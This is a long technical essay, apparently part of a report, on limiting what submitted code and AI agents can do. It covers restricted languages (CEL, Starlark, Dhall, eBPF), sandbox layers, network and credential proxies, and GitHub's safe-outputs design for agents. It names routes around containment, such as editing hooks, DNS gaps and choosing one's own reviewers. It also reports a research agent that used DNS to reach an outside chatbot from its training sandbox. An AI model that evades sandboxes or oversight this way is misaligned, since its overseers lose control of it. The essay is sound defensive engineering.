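Kubernetes measures the computation a CEL expression uses in units that don't depend on the hardware. A simple comparison uses 1 unit, and matching text against a pattern uses roughly the length of the pattern times the length of the text. The server stops an expression that exceeds its limit. pkg.go.dev's *cel* (2024), the documentation for one version of the code, gives a limit of 1,000,000 units for each evaluation, or about 0.1 seconds, and 10,000,000 units for all the expressions in one policy binding or custom object, or about a second.

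For some types of object, the server also estimates the most computation a rule could need when somebody submits it, and refuses the rule if the estimate is too high. This protects the server but can frustrate the people who write the rules. If the schema sets no maximum length for a list, the estimate has to allow for a very long one. With 10,000 images and 10,000 approved names, the example rule could need 100 million comparisons. *Exceeded Your Validation Cost Budget* (Speed, 2024) discusses relatively simple rules that the server rejects because it estimates that they could need over 100 times the computation allowed.

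The remedy is usually easy. Google's *Kubernetes CRD Validation Using CEL* (2023) advises authors to declare a maximum size for every list, map and text field. It also explains that a rule normally exceeds the estimated limit only if it compares every item in a collection of unlimited size with every other item, or does something even slower. Google elsewhere says that CEL evaluates in linear time, but rules like these take longer than that.

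### Starlark and the functions a host adds

Starlark is a dialect of Python for writing configuration, originally developed for the build tool Bazel. It has variables, functions and loops, so it can express much more than CEL. Bazel's *Starlark Language* forbids recursion, in which a function calls itself.

Bazel's *Design of Skylark* (2017), which uses Starlark's earlier name, explains that evaluating a file had to produce the same result every time, so the designers removed access to files, networks, dates and times. They also fixed the order in which a program goes through a dictionary (a collection of named values), because a different order could change the result.

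The Starlark project describes the language as safe for running untrusted code. That is reasonable for the core language, but a Starlark interpreter normally runs inside a larger application, the host, which can add its own functions. The specification for the Go implementation of Starlark therefore allows for programs that have side effects on the host.

If a host application adds a function to Starlark that sends network requests, every caller's program can send them too. Terraform's External data source similarly lets a configuration file start a program. Anyone auditing a Starlark system therefore needs the list of added functions. If the list is short, the system resembles the loader that Miller and Shapiro proposed, which starts a program with only the references its caller supplies.

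Starlark programmers give up recursion and ordinary Python libraries in return for repeatable results. The language puts no useful limit on how much computation a program can do, since the ten nested loops are valid Starlark, so a host that accepts programs from strangers also needs to limit their time and memory.

### Dhall and its imports

Dhall is a configuration language in which evaluation always terminates. Its author announced it on the blog Haskell for All (2016) as an answer to people who object to programmable configuration files. Every Dhall file reduces to a normal form, in which all possible calculation has been done. For a configuration file, the normal form is usually plain data.

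Dhall also checks types before evaluation. A company could require a file to produce a record containing a service name and a whole number of copies. The result will then have exactly those two fields, however complicated the file is.

According to the announcement, a Dhall program could still run for longer than the age of the universe, but this is unlikely to happen by accident. Colleagues' mistakes are therefore less of a concern, but a company that accepts files from strangers would still need a time limit, because someone could write such a program deliberately.

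The only side effect Dhall permits is fetching other Dhall expressions from a file or a web address. An imported expression can't start a program, but it can change the result, which creates the same problem as a movable tag in GitHub Actions. Dhall offers the same remedy, pinning the import to a hash.

Dhall's simplicity means it lacks some ordinary operations. In the 2016 version, a program couldn't test whether two pieces of text were equal, so an author who wanted more copies in production would have had to represent the environment as something other than text, such as a true-or-false value.

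### Checking a program before the kernel runs it

The Linux kernel can run small programs that users load into it, for example to filter network traffic. These programs use an instruction set called eBPF, which can express unsafe programs. A checker called the verifier therefore accepts a program only if it can prove the program safe.

eBPF Docs' *Verifier* lists some of the rules. A program must finish within a reasonable time, for instance, and must not read uninitialized memory. The verifier follows every path through the program and records the range of values that each variable could have. If a value lies between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it is above 20, the verifier examines one path with values from 10 to 20 and another with values from 21 to 30. If both paths then used the value to look up an entry in a table numbered 0 to 24, the second could go past the end of the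 table, so the verifier would reject the whole program.

An accepted eBPF program needs almost no checks while it runs, so it is fast. In *BPF and security* (Edge, 2023), eBPF's creator, Alexei Starovoitov, contrasts this with a sandbox, which can run arbitrary code but has to keep checking it.

The verifier stops after examining a million instructions, and an instruction that it examines on several paths counts once for each path. According to eBPF Docs, a loop with 20 instructions and a few branches that runs up to 100 times counts as several thousand instructions toward that limit.

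Developers sometimes have to rewrite a safe program to get it accepted. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to get around problems with the verifier. The most common change, with 27 cases, was to split up a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. BMC's developers had to split it into seven parts.

In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections and found that mistakes in the programs caused 191 of them. In the other 44, the source code was correct, and the fix belonged in the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). Most of the cases came from developers who had already run into trouble, so they don't show how often the verifier refuses safe programs.

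AI models also often fail to satisfy the verifier. Zheng and colleagues gave three models 75 programs to repair. Given only the verifier's log, the models repaired between 0 and 37% of the programs on the first attempt. A clearer explanation of each rejection raised the success rates by 11 to 21 percentage points. Stronger models would probably do better, but a team that makes an agent write in a restricted language should also give it good error messages.

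### A harmless program with a harmful result

Suppose an engineer is allowed to submit a Dhall file, and the executor evaluates it and sends the resulting manifest to Kubernetes. The file can't run commands during evaluation, but it could produce a manifest for a privileged container that runs as *installer*, the account that controls the whole cluster. Dhall's type checker could require the account name to be text, but it would then accept "installer" as well as "viewer".

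The earlier definition of authority can include this extra step. If evaluate(a) is the result of running the caller's program a, and the executor then acts on that result, the operation has this authority:

authority = ⋃ effects(evaluate(a), c, e), for every a in A

A Dhall file can contain a finished manifest and return it without calculating anything. If the company accepts any manifest as the result, a caller can therefore still do everything that `apply` allowed. The benefit of Dhall is that evaluating the file adds almost nothing to what the caller can do, whereas a Python script that generated the same manifests could also do whatever Python can do on the executor's machine.

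Safe evaluation and safe effects therefore need separate checks. The check on effects, such as an admission policy, should examine the result instead of the source, because the source may compute the account name without containing it literally. Dhall's normal form makes this easier because the checker only has to read data.

Someone with permission to edit a CEL admission rule could replace it with one that is always true, which would accept every manifest. CEL's limits don't prevent this, because the new rule would be safe to evaluate and would still only produce true or false.

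Cavalcante explains in *Starlark in Bazel* that Bazel first evaluates the Starlark code, which creates a set of actions, and later runs those actions in a sandbox. Starlark's restrictions limit the evaluation, but the actions can run ordinary programs such as compilers, so only the sandbox limits what they do.

The Linux kernel documentation makes a similar distinction for eBPF. The verifier guarantees that a program calls the kernel's functions with valid arguments, but developers have to consider whether each function is safe before making it available to programs. Some network programs are also allowed to discard packets, and one that discarded every packet could pass the verifier and still cut the machine off from the network.

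### The pressure to add features

Users of a restricted language eventually need something it can't express. For example, schemas for custom object types in Kubernetes originally supported only fixed kinds of rule, which *KEP-2876* lists as type checks, text patterns and limits on numbers. None of these could compare one field with another.

A company that needed to compare fields could run a webhook, a separate program that the API server calls to check each object. The Kubernetes proposal instead added CEL expressions to the schemas. It also suggested using them later for admission control, which Kubernetes has since done. The change added programming constructs to a format for describing data, but it may well have made clusters safer, because a webhook can be any program.

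Kubernetes has kept adding functions to CEL, including some for IP addresses in version 1.31 and for software version numbers in 1.34. Most of these only calculate. The functions for web addresses, for example, split an address into parts but don't fetch the page. Another set checks whether a user is allowed to perform some action. The result depends on current permissions, so the same manifest could pass once and later fail if those permissions change.

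eBPF has grown in a similar way. For version 5.2 of the kernel, Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* still said it was "not clear yet" whether loops could be safe. The next version, 5.3, accepted loops if the verifier could establish that they would end. Until then, developers had often written out the body of a loop as many times as it might run. Leaving out a feature has costs too, since people resort to awkward programs or press for an exception that lets them submit ordinary scripts.

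Even Dhall has gained features, including functions for displaying dates and times, according to its changelog on Stackage. These don't appear to weaken its guarantees, because turning a date into text doesn't require reading the clock. A function that returned the current time would make results vary from day to day.

### Flaws in the checkers

All these guarantees depend on the software that enforces them. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,234 eBPF flaws from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 389 (17.4%) were in the verifier and 1,577 (70.6%) were in the runtime, the kernel code that programs use after the verifier has accepted them. The rest were in the compiler that produces machine code and in supporting tools. A perfect verifier would therefore have left more than 80% of the flaws in place. The count includes bugs that developers fixed without a public security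 notice, so it isn't a count of successful attacks.

Making a checker less restrictive can introduce new flaws. Some researchers have proposed letting a program's author supply a proof of safety when the verifier can't find one. The kernel then only has to check the proof, which should allow it to accept more safe programs. *Keel* (2026) formally describes such proof checkers and reports 13 previously unknown bugs found in the process, some of which could let an unsafe program through. It proposes a formally verified checker instead.

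Limits on computation can also fail. A 2024 bug report on GitHub concerned the CEL functions that look up a user's permissions, which Kubernetes had deliberately set at 350,000 units per check. A policy with a budget of 10,000,000 units should have been able to make at most 28 checks, but a developer found that it could make 29 without reaching the limit. For admission policies, the server was counting each check as only 1 unit.

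The kernel's developers no longer rely on the verifier alone. Users without special privileges could once load two types of eBPF program. Edge reports that researchers repeatedly found ways to use eBPF to exploit processor flaws, and the developers eventually added an option to disable unprivileged use. The option is on by default, and an August 2025 message on Openwall quoted the same default.

Starovoitov compares permission to load eBPF programs with permission to load kernel modules, which can crash the machine. He therefore objects to treating every verifier bug as a security vulnerability. A reader of the article replied that if the verifier isn't a security boundary, a locked-down kernel should refuse eBPF programs it can't authenticate, as it already refuses unsigned modules. The reader's argument seems right for any company that accepts programs from people it doesn't trust, because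 those people have a reason to look for verifier bugs.

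## Running the argument in a sandbox with few credentials

A sandbox accepts programs in any language and limits the files, connections and credentials they can use. Because these limits restrict what the executor can reach, an operation that accepts any script carries less authority.

### Starting a program with nothing

When a deploy server starts a script, the script normally gets access to everything the server's account can use. An engineer who wants to confine it has to remove its access to files, passwords and connections one by one, and may miss some. The loader that Miller and Shapiro describe instead takes a new program's code and a list of references, and starts the program with access to only those references. The loader must also make sure, by checking the code or with help from the hardware, that the program can't break the system's rules, for example by forging a reference.

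From then on, the program can gain access only through something it can already reach. Miller and Shapiro describe this as "only connectivity begets connectivity".

In their example, Cassie wants to use a calculator program from Max, whom she doesn't trust. They compare it with a pocket calculator from before wireless, whose buyer could see that no wires came out of it. Max supplies only the code, and Cassie starts it with a loader, giving it only the references she chooses. If none of them leads to Max, the calculator can't send him her figures, whatever the code contains. Cassie couldn't be sure of this if Max ran the calculator on his own website, because she couldn't tell what it was already connected to.

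Miller and Shapiro's reasoning covers only the channels that the system's rules describe. A program might still leak information through others, such as the timing of its work.

### Why checks inside the application are not enough

Mainstream operating systems don't start programs this way, so engineers have to add restrictions, and where they add them matters. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, considers coding agents that check each tool call before acting on it. The check can read the command and its arguments, but once the agent's software starts a subprocess (a separate program that carries out the command), it can no longer monitor or control what happens. Attackers use this to reach a restricted tool through a permitted one. Restrictions in the operating system still apply to subprocesses, because it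 handles the file accesses and connections of every process in the sandbox, however the process started.

The red team says the sandbox must block connections to arbitrary sites, writes to files outside the project's directory, and all writes to the agent's configuration files. Configuration files need their own rule because they can define hooks, which are commands that the agent's software runs automatically at certain moments, often outside the sandbox. If a sandboxed program could edit a hook, it could get its own commands run outside the sandbox.

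Many agents sandbox only their shell commands, so hooks and local tool servers run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole development environment. It also advises asking the user for approval each time an action would break the sandbox's rules, since a saved approval for one legitimate edit would also cover an attacker's later edit.

### What each kind of isolation removes

The lightest option is a restricted process, which runs as usual except that the kernel (the core of the operating system) refuses some of its requests. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that does this on Linux. The tool gives the kernel the rules known in advance, such as which directories the program may read. A supervising process makes the decisions that depend on what the program is doing, such as whether it may connect to a particular address.

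Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start time on the test workstation. The database Redis handled as many requests inside Sandlock as outside it, but only about 76% as many in Docker, a common container system. When Sandlock's supervisor had to check network messages, a short request and its reply together took about 35 microseconds longer. That delay hardly matters to an agent that waits at least a tenth of a second for its model.

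A restricted process still sends its requests to the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the process escape. Wang and Zheng don't claim to protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile programs on a machine that several customers share.

A container gives a program its own view of the machine's files, processes and network, which hides the other applications, but the program still uses the machine's kernel. gVisor, a user-space kernel, sits between the two and handles the container's requests, so less of the machine's kernel is exposed. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents in healthcare, puts gVisor's overhead at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection and about 20 to 40% for sequential file reads. It considers this acceptable because the agent spends far longer waiting for its model.

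A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to get through the virtualization software to reach the host machine. Firecracker and Kata Containers run small virtual machines that can start quickly enough to give each job a new one.

WebAssembly, a set of instructions for a simulated processor, comes closest to Miller and Shapiro's loader. *Accelerating QUIC Encryption in WebAssembly Using WASM-SIMD* (2026) explains that a WebAssembly module has its own memory and interacts with the host application only through explicit imports and exports. If the host doesn't supply a function for opening files, the module can't open any. As with Starlark, an auditor needs the list of functions the host has added.

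The same paper cites tests in which fast WebAssembly runtimes came within 20% of the speed of ordinary code on x86-64 processors and within 35% on Armv8. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) measured a slowdown of 22 to 24% with a different runtime. Compatibility may be a bigger obstacle than speed, because developers have to compile a program for WebAssembly first. A deployment script that calls a dozen Linux tools can't run there without changes.

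Published start-up times vary widely. The table compares Wang and Zheng's figures with those in *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing system called Edera.

| Isolation | Wang and Zheng | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | about 6 ms | |
| Docker | about 300 ms | 570 ms |
| gVisor | about 200 ms | 680 ms |
| Firecracker | about 100 ms | 2,400 ms |
| Kata Containers | | 1,900 ms |

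Firecracker is faster than Docker in one column and about four times slower in the other. Wang and Zheng benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker themselves, so their figures for Firecracker and gVisor are weaker evidence. The results also depend on whether a test counts the time needed to prepare the machine's disk.

Even a 2.4-second startup is negligible for a deployment that takes several minutes. If an agent runs 30 short commands a minute, starting a virtual machine for each would add 72 seconds, so its developers would probably keep one machine running for the whole session. But NVIDIA points out that a long-running sandbox accumulates passwords, code and temporary files that an attacker could use, and suggests destroying and rebuilding it on a schedule.

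### Outbound network rules

A program in a perfectly isolated virtual machine can still do harm if the machine can connect to the billing database. It can also send out anything it can read. The usual remedy is to block all outgoing connections except a few allowed by name.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that runs each agent job in a Firecracker virtual machine with no network card. Every connection goes through a proxy on the host, the physical machine underneath. The proxy looks up each name itself and connects only to the address it has checked. Even if the allowlist permits them by mistake, the proxy refuses connections to the company's private addresses and to the cloud metadata address, from which a program on a cloud machine can often obtain that machine's credentials.

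Some network filters don't cover DNS, the internet's system for looking up names. Letting only the proxy look up names closes that gap. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot from a training sandbox through DNS, which the sandbox's network filter didn't cover.

These rules control which hosts a program can contact but, as Ghosh makes clear, not what it sends to those hosts. An allowed host might pass the data on. An AI agent also has to contact its model, so whatever the agent reads may go to the company that runs the model.

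### Using a credential without holding it

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that a program that holds an API key (a password for software) can both use the key and reveal it. A credential proxy lets the program use the key without being able to reveal it. In Ghosh's system, the virtual machine contains only a placeholder, which the program puts in its requests. A proxy outside the virtual machine replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only in one header and only for the hosts that the key belongs to.

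The proxy achieves little if the sandbox has another identity it can use. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) therefore also requires that the sandbox have no cloud identity of its own. The paper tests a platform by running code inside it that looks for secrets in environment variables, 12 well-known file locations and the metadata addresses of two cloud providers. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses placeholders to protect a gateway that authorizes tool calls. The gateway inserts the secret only after approving a call, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no secret to use.

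A credential proxy prevents theft of a key more reliably than misuse of it. If the key for an image registry can also delete images, a hostile program can send a deletion request and the proxy will attach the key. Jin and colleagues' broker addresses this by offering the agent a narrow action instead of general use of the key, but this again requires defining narrow operations.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists them among the available protections but finds that agent software still handles secrets in an ad hoc way. Expiry doesn't prevent harm during the job, because a script may need only seconds to delete a database.

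HashiCorp's hosted Terraform service strongly isolates runs from each other but gives each run a lot of access. It creates a new environment immediately before each `plan` or `apply` and destroys it afterwards. This keeps customers apart and prevents one run from leaving a program behind for the next. But it does little to protect a workspace that runs a hostile file, because the code in a run can still read that workspace's secrets.

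HashiCorp recommends replacing stored passwords with dynamic credentials, which the service generates for each operation and which expire when the operation ends. A hostile provider could then no longer steal a cloud password that works for years.

### Flaws in the isolation layers

All of these layers have had flaws. In November 2025, Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) announced fixes for several flaws in runC, the program that starts many containers. Some of them might have let a program escape its container. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) reported a flaw in Firecracker that might have let an administrator inside a virtual machine run code on the host. About two and a half months earlier, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) had reported a flaw in the jailer, a companion program that comes with Firecracker as a second line of defence. Ghosh's system doesn't use the jailer yet.

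Flaws have also affected live services. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in October a flaw exposed host memory to virtual machines in the hosting company Vercel's sandboxes. Researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests. A month later, researchers used another flaw to read 127 GB of memory from a host at the cloud provider DigitalOcean, according to *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026).

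The developers of the WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime published 12 security advisories on one day in April 2026, three times their total for 2025. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) rates two of them critical and says the team found 11 of the 12 with new AI tools. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports two more critical flaws in October. One of April's critical flaws was in a part of the compiler that researchers had formally verified, but nobody had updated the verified model after a later change to the code. Once the team updated the model, verification revealed the same flaw.

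These counts don't show which layer is safest, because a project that searches hard for flaws will publish more of them. AI tools have made that search much easier for both defenders and attackers.

Sandbox escapes affect where a company should keep its credentials. If the credential proxy runs on the same host as the sandbox, a program that escapes may reach the real keys. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the network rules, file rules and credentials in a second virtual machine, which hardware isolates from both the agent's machine and the host. An agent that takes over its own machine, or even colludes with the host, can't read the keys or change the rules as long as the second machine and the hardware are not compromised.

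On a development board, Airlock reduced file performance and increased the delay for small messages by less than 15% each, but it cut network bandwidth by half or more. The researchers expect this to have a limited effect on typical agent tasks, which mostly don't move large amounts of data.

### A reference architecture for agents on Kubernetes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) combines many of these layers in a design for AI agents that manage clusters. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. The agent's pod can contact only the name-lookup service, a gateway and its AI model, so it has no route to the Kubernetes API server. To change anything in the cluster, the agent has to send its request to the gateway, which passes approved calls to separate tool servers that hold the credentials.

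Scripts that the agent writes run in separate pods isolated by gVisor or Kata. These pods have no service account token, no permissions in the cluster and normally no outgoing connections. Admission policies repeat some of the gateway's checks, so those checks still apply if somebody steals a token and contacts the API server directly.

The October 2026 paper reports no measurements of attack success, delay or cost. Podala Narasimha works through four attacks in theory and proposes experiments for later. The paper gives a plausible account of how the layers fit together, but a company can't tell from it how often they would fail or how much they would slow an agent down.

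Podala Narasimha found no managed sandbox in Amazon's Kubernetes service, so customers had to install and update their own. Some of these details are already out of date. On 17 November, *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported that AWS was introducing sandboxes that give containers the security boundary of a virtual machine.

### One deployment, before and after each layer

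Suppose the checkout team submits a Python script that reads a settings file, looks up the newest build in the company's image registry and prints a manifest. A deploy server runs the script and then applies the manifest with a production token, which can create and change any workload in the shop namespace. The server also has a registry password and a cloud role, and can connect to the billing database and the internet.

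Each row of the table adds a layer to those above it.

| Layer added | What the script can reach while it runs |
|---|---|
| none | all the server's files, including the production token and registry password; the cloud role; the billing database; the internet; other jobs on the server; the server's kernel |
| restricted process | the settings file, a scratch directory and the registry password; the same network, and through it the cloud role; a view of other jobs; the server's kernel |
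| container | the same, without the view of other jobs |
| gVisor or a small virtual machine | the same, with much less direct exposure to the server's kernel |
| outbound network rule | the settings file, the scratch directory, the registry password and the registry |
| credential proxy outside the sandbox | the same, but the script can only use the registry password, not read it |
| short-lived registry credential | the same, and a copy leaked from the proxy soon stops working |

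WebAssembly could replace most of the middle rows if the team compiled its script into a module with two imported functions, one to read the settings and one to query the registry.

By the last row, a hostile script can do almost nothing except print text, but the deploy server applies that text as a manifest, using the production token. As with a Dhall file, limits on the evaluation don't limit the result. Unless another check stops it, the manifest can run an unapproved image under the most powerful service account in shop. The new pod may also be able to connect to the billing database, which the outbound rule blocked the script from reaching.

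The earlier definition of an operation's authority can be split to show this. Let c₁ and e₁ be the credentials and environment of the sandbox, and c₂ and e₂ those with which the server applies the result:

authority = ⋃ [effects(a, c₁, e₁) ∪ effects(evaluate(a), c₂, e₂)], for every a in A

Every layer in the table shrinks the first term without changing the second. For an operation that runs tests and prints a report for people to read, the second term is nearly empty, so the sandbox limits almost everything. A deploy operation has to change something outside the sandbox to be useful, so its second term can't be empty.

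The company can make the second term smaller by using a production token that covers only a namespace reserved for checkout, or an admission policy that restricts the image and the service account. It could also isolate the new pod and limit its connections. But the checkout service has to read orders and charge customers' cards, so a hostile version could misuse the same data and connections.

A restart that the rules allow may still be the wrong thing to do, and the designers of these sandboxes acknowledge this problem. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of authorized remote services from Airlock's guarantees, and Podala Narasimha's list of remaining risks includes harmful actions that comply with every policy.

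In Ghosh's system, an agent's changes to a project leave the virtual machine as a patch, which is a list of edits to files. A separate program decides on each file before the system writes anything, and sensitive files need a person's explicit consent. The check matters because a changed file may define a build pipeline, which would later run outside the sandbox with its own credentials. The system also keeps a signed record of each decision, but Ghosh notes that an intact record doesn't prove the job was harmless.

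## Separating the request from its execution and tying approval to exact content

In Ghosh's system, an agent can only propose edits, and a separate program decides which to make. Designers can divide any operation this way. An untrusted caller, such as an AI agent, describes the change it wants as structured data. A trusted process checks the request and carries it out with credentials that the caller never receives.

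The deploy operation in the earlier examples already works roughly like this, since the engineer has no access to the production servers. A stricter version makes sense for an AI agent, which may run a lot of code and read a lot of untrusted text before making a request. If the trusted process waits until the agent has stopped, it can examine all the agent's requests together, and the agent can no longer change them.

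### How GitHub runs agents without write access

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents inside GitHub Actions, for example to sort bug reports or write missing tests. GitHub's *Under the hood*, a design post from March 2026, explains that the steps of an ordinary run share one trust domain, so an agent could read credentials meant for other steps. The designers assumed an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't and would misuse legitimate channels.

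The agent runs in its own container behind a firewall. A proxy outside the container holds the key for the AI model, and a separate gateway holds the credentials for the agent's other tools. The agent can read the repository but can't write to it.

Suppose the agent wants to report a bug. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, describes the steps:

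1. The agent calls a tool named `create_issue` with a title and a description.
2. A small server checks the form of the call and adds it to a file as one line of data.
3. After the agent finishes, GitHub Actions passes the file to a second job.
4. The second job, which has permission to create issues, checks the request and creates the issue.

The agent gets a success message at step 2, but this only means that the server has recorded the request.

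The second job runs its checks in a fixed order and stops a request at the first check it fails. It first checks the request against its schema and passes on only the fields that the schema or the workflow's settings declare, so an agent can't add an extra option. It then counts the requests of each type. By default, an agent may create one issue per run. If the workflow's author raises the limit to three and the agent asks for four, the job refuses all four, because carrying out only some of them could leave an inconsistent state.

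The job also controls the target. If issue 42 started the workflow, the agent can normally comment only on issue 42, and the job ignores any other number the agent supplies. The author can choose another fixed target or explicitly let the agent pick. Requests that affect other repositories fail unless the author has listed those repositories by name. The agent therefore usually can't choose the target, unlike the caller of Hardy's compiler, which did its damage because the caller could name any file.

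The job cleans the text so that other programs don't treat it as instructions. Some repositories have bots that run commands from comments beginning with a slash, such as "/close", so the job puts a backslash before the slash. It also disables mentions of people whom the agent may not notify. If the author has listed approved websites, the job removes links to any others. Otherwise, it keeps ordinary web links.

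GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a further check in which an AI model examines the requests and any code changes for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. If the model reports a threat, the workflow fails and the second job does not carry out the requests. Like Claude Code's classifier, this model can miss threats, and the text it reads may contain instructions written to mislead it.

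### What the specification leaves open

The specification states a residual risk for each type of attack it considers. An agent may stay within every configured limit and still produce content that looks legitimate but is wrong for the situation. For example, an agent allowed to post only one comment could use it to tell users that a serious security flaw is harmless. GitHub recommends monitoring and periodic review for this risk.

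An attacker who takes over the repository can rewrite the workflow. GitHub's compiler, which turns the author's settings into a workflow file, records a hash of those settings, and the workflow checks the hash before it runs. This detects a change to the settings or the workflow file alone, but an attacker who controls the repository can presumably change both.

The agent may also be able to influence a trusted process through the files it leaves behind. To prepare a code change, a process with a GitHub token must find the right copy of the repository in a workspace the agent can write to. The agent could plant a directory whose settings identify it as a different repository. GitHub makes the process check the compiler's own list first and limits any search to the workspace, but acknowledges that false settings could still redirect a permitted operation to a different directory.

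The separation also does not guarantee that a person sees the result. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that the second job may publish content or merge pull requests automatically, depending on how the author configured it.

### When the permitted request is a code change

Unlike a bug report, which is only text, a pull request contains code that somebody may later run. Every implementation of the specification has to support pull requests.

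The agent edits files and commits the changes in its own workspace. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, GitHub exports these commits as a patch. The second job applies the patch to a new branch and opens a pull request, which is a draft by default. The job can treat the patch as data because it only has to write the new lines into files, not run them.

By default, the patch may change up to 100 files and contain up to 1,024 KB. It may change ordinary source code, but a separate rule covers files that affect what other tools do:

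- lists of the outside packages a project installs, such as `package.json`
- instructions for AI agents, such as `AGENTS.md`
- the `.github` directory, which contains the workflow files, and any other top-level directory whose name starts with a dot
- `CODEOWNERS`, which determines who has to review changes
- common documents such as the project's README, because agents often read them

The author can have the job refuse changes to these files, open an issue for a person to decide, or allow the changes. Protecting `CODEOWNERS` is especially useful because an agent that could edit it might be able to choose its own reviewers.

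This list works like a blocklist, so any file not on it passes. It doesn't include ordinary test files or scripts, although the wfx attacker sometimes put malware in such scripts. The author can also add an allowlist, which makes the job refuse the whole patch if it touches a file not on the allowlist. For example, an allowlist could limit an agent that writes release notes to changing one directory. A file has to pass both checks, so a workflow file stays protected even if it is on the allowlist.

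Git can write unusual characters in a file name as escape codes, and a checker that doesn't decode them might fail to match the name. GitHub requires the checker to decode them first, and to check for protected files again after applying the patch. It also lets an author exempt one file, such as a project's top-level `pyproject.toml`, without exempting every file of the same name.

The second job does not run the agent's code, but other programs can run it later:

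| Event | Where the agent's code can run |
|---|---|
| the job opens a pull request with GitHub's default token | nowhere yet, because this does not start the repository's automated tests |
| the author has added a second token to start the tests | the test machine, possibly before anyone has read the code |
| a colleague tries out the branch | the colleague's computer |
| somebody merges the pull request | the release pipeline, and then wherever the company runs the software |

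GitHub's *Triggering CI* explains the first two rows. GitHub holds back the tests to stop workflows from triggering each other in a chain. Many authors will want the tests to run, since the results help a reviewer judge the change. With a second token, the job adds an empty commit to the branch, which starts the tests in the normal way. The branch is normally in the main repository, so GitHub's restrictions on code from forks don't apply. The tests may therefore have access to secrets before a reviewer has approved anything, as with `plan` in Terraform.

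The specification also includes two experimental requests that could take a person out of the process. One lets an agent approve a workflow run that is waiting for permission. The author must list the workflows the agent may approve, and the job won't approve a run if the pull request changes a protected file. The other lets an agent merge a pull request after the required tests and reviews, but never into the repository's default branch or a protected one.

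An agent that can only open pull requests cannot directly run code in production. Its authority still includes whatever its code does once others accept it, and that code runs with the credentials of the programs that run it. The review largely determines how tightly that authority is limited.

### What a reviewer adds

Unlike a schema or a list of permitted files, a reviewer can judge whether a change makes sense. If somebody asked an agent to correct a spelling mistake and the pull request also adds a network connection, a reviewer may notice that the connection has nothing to do with the request, even if every line is valid, in a permitted file and within the size limit.

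A reviewer may also have a lot to read, since Barrak and colleagues found that agents' infrastructure pull requests are often much longer than people's. A harmful change can look like an improvement. The unsafe commit at Snowflake included an attempt to neutralise quotation marks, which could easily have reassured a hurried reviewer.

Claude Code users accept most approval requests, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure how well they catch harmful changes, because most of the requests may be harmless. A proper test would be to plant known faults in realistic changes and count how many the reviewers find. The test would also need harmless changes, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

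Until a company has such evidence about its own reviewers, it seems safer to treat review as one layer of protection. The company can make review easier by asking agents for small changes with a single purpose. It can also keep valuable credentials off the machines that run tests, so that a harmful change does less damage if it runs before review or passes it.

### Approving one thing and running another

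A review is wasted if different code runs afterwards. This can happen when an engineer approves a workflow that fetches an action by a movable tag, because the approval covers only the tag's name, which can later point to different code. This happened to users of tj-actions/changed-files.

Pull requests have the same problem, because somebody can add a commit after the reviewer has read the code. GitHub attaches an agent's review to the commit the agent saw, even if there is a newer one. To prevent the newer commit from being merged without review, the repository must also require a new review after each change.

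**Pinning** replaces a movable name with a hash of the content. A team that wants to pin an action takes these steps:

1. The team looks up the commit that the tag currently points to.
2. A colleague reviews the code in that commit.
3. The team writes the commit's full hash in the workflow file in place of the tag.
4. The runner fetches that exact commit each time, even if the tag has moved.

The second step is easy to skip. GitHub's compiler for agentic workflows pins some actions automatically, which protects a workflow if someone later moves a tag. But if an attacker had already moved the tag, the compiler would pin the attacker's code. A pinned action, like an approved image, can also still download and run new code.

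**A saved plan** prevents a similar problem in Terraform. Suppose a reviewer approves a preview on Monday and a colleague runs `apply` on Tuesday. Unless the colleague supplies Monday's plan, Terraform computes a new one, which might include somebody else's edit or a newer machine image. To apply what the reviewer approved, the team can do the following:

1. An engineer runs `plan` and saves the result to a file.
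2. The reviewer reads the changes listed in that file.
3. The team stores the file where the person requesting the change can't replace it.
4. The executor runs `apply` with the saved file.

Terraform then makes the saved changes without computing new ones. If its record of the infrastructure has changed since the preview, it rejects the saved plan, and the team needs a new plan and a new approval. A saved plan can contain passwords, so the team has to restrict who can read it. The review also comes too late to stop hostile code that runs during `plan`.

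**A signed build record** connects reviewed source code to the program that a company deploys. A reviewer usually approves source code, but a cluster runs a container image built from it. The image's hash identifies the image exactly but does not show which source code went into it. A signed record supplies that connection:

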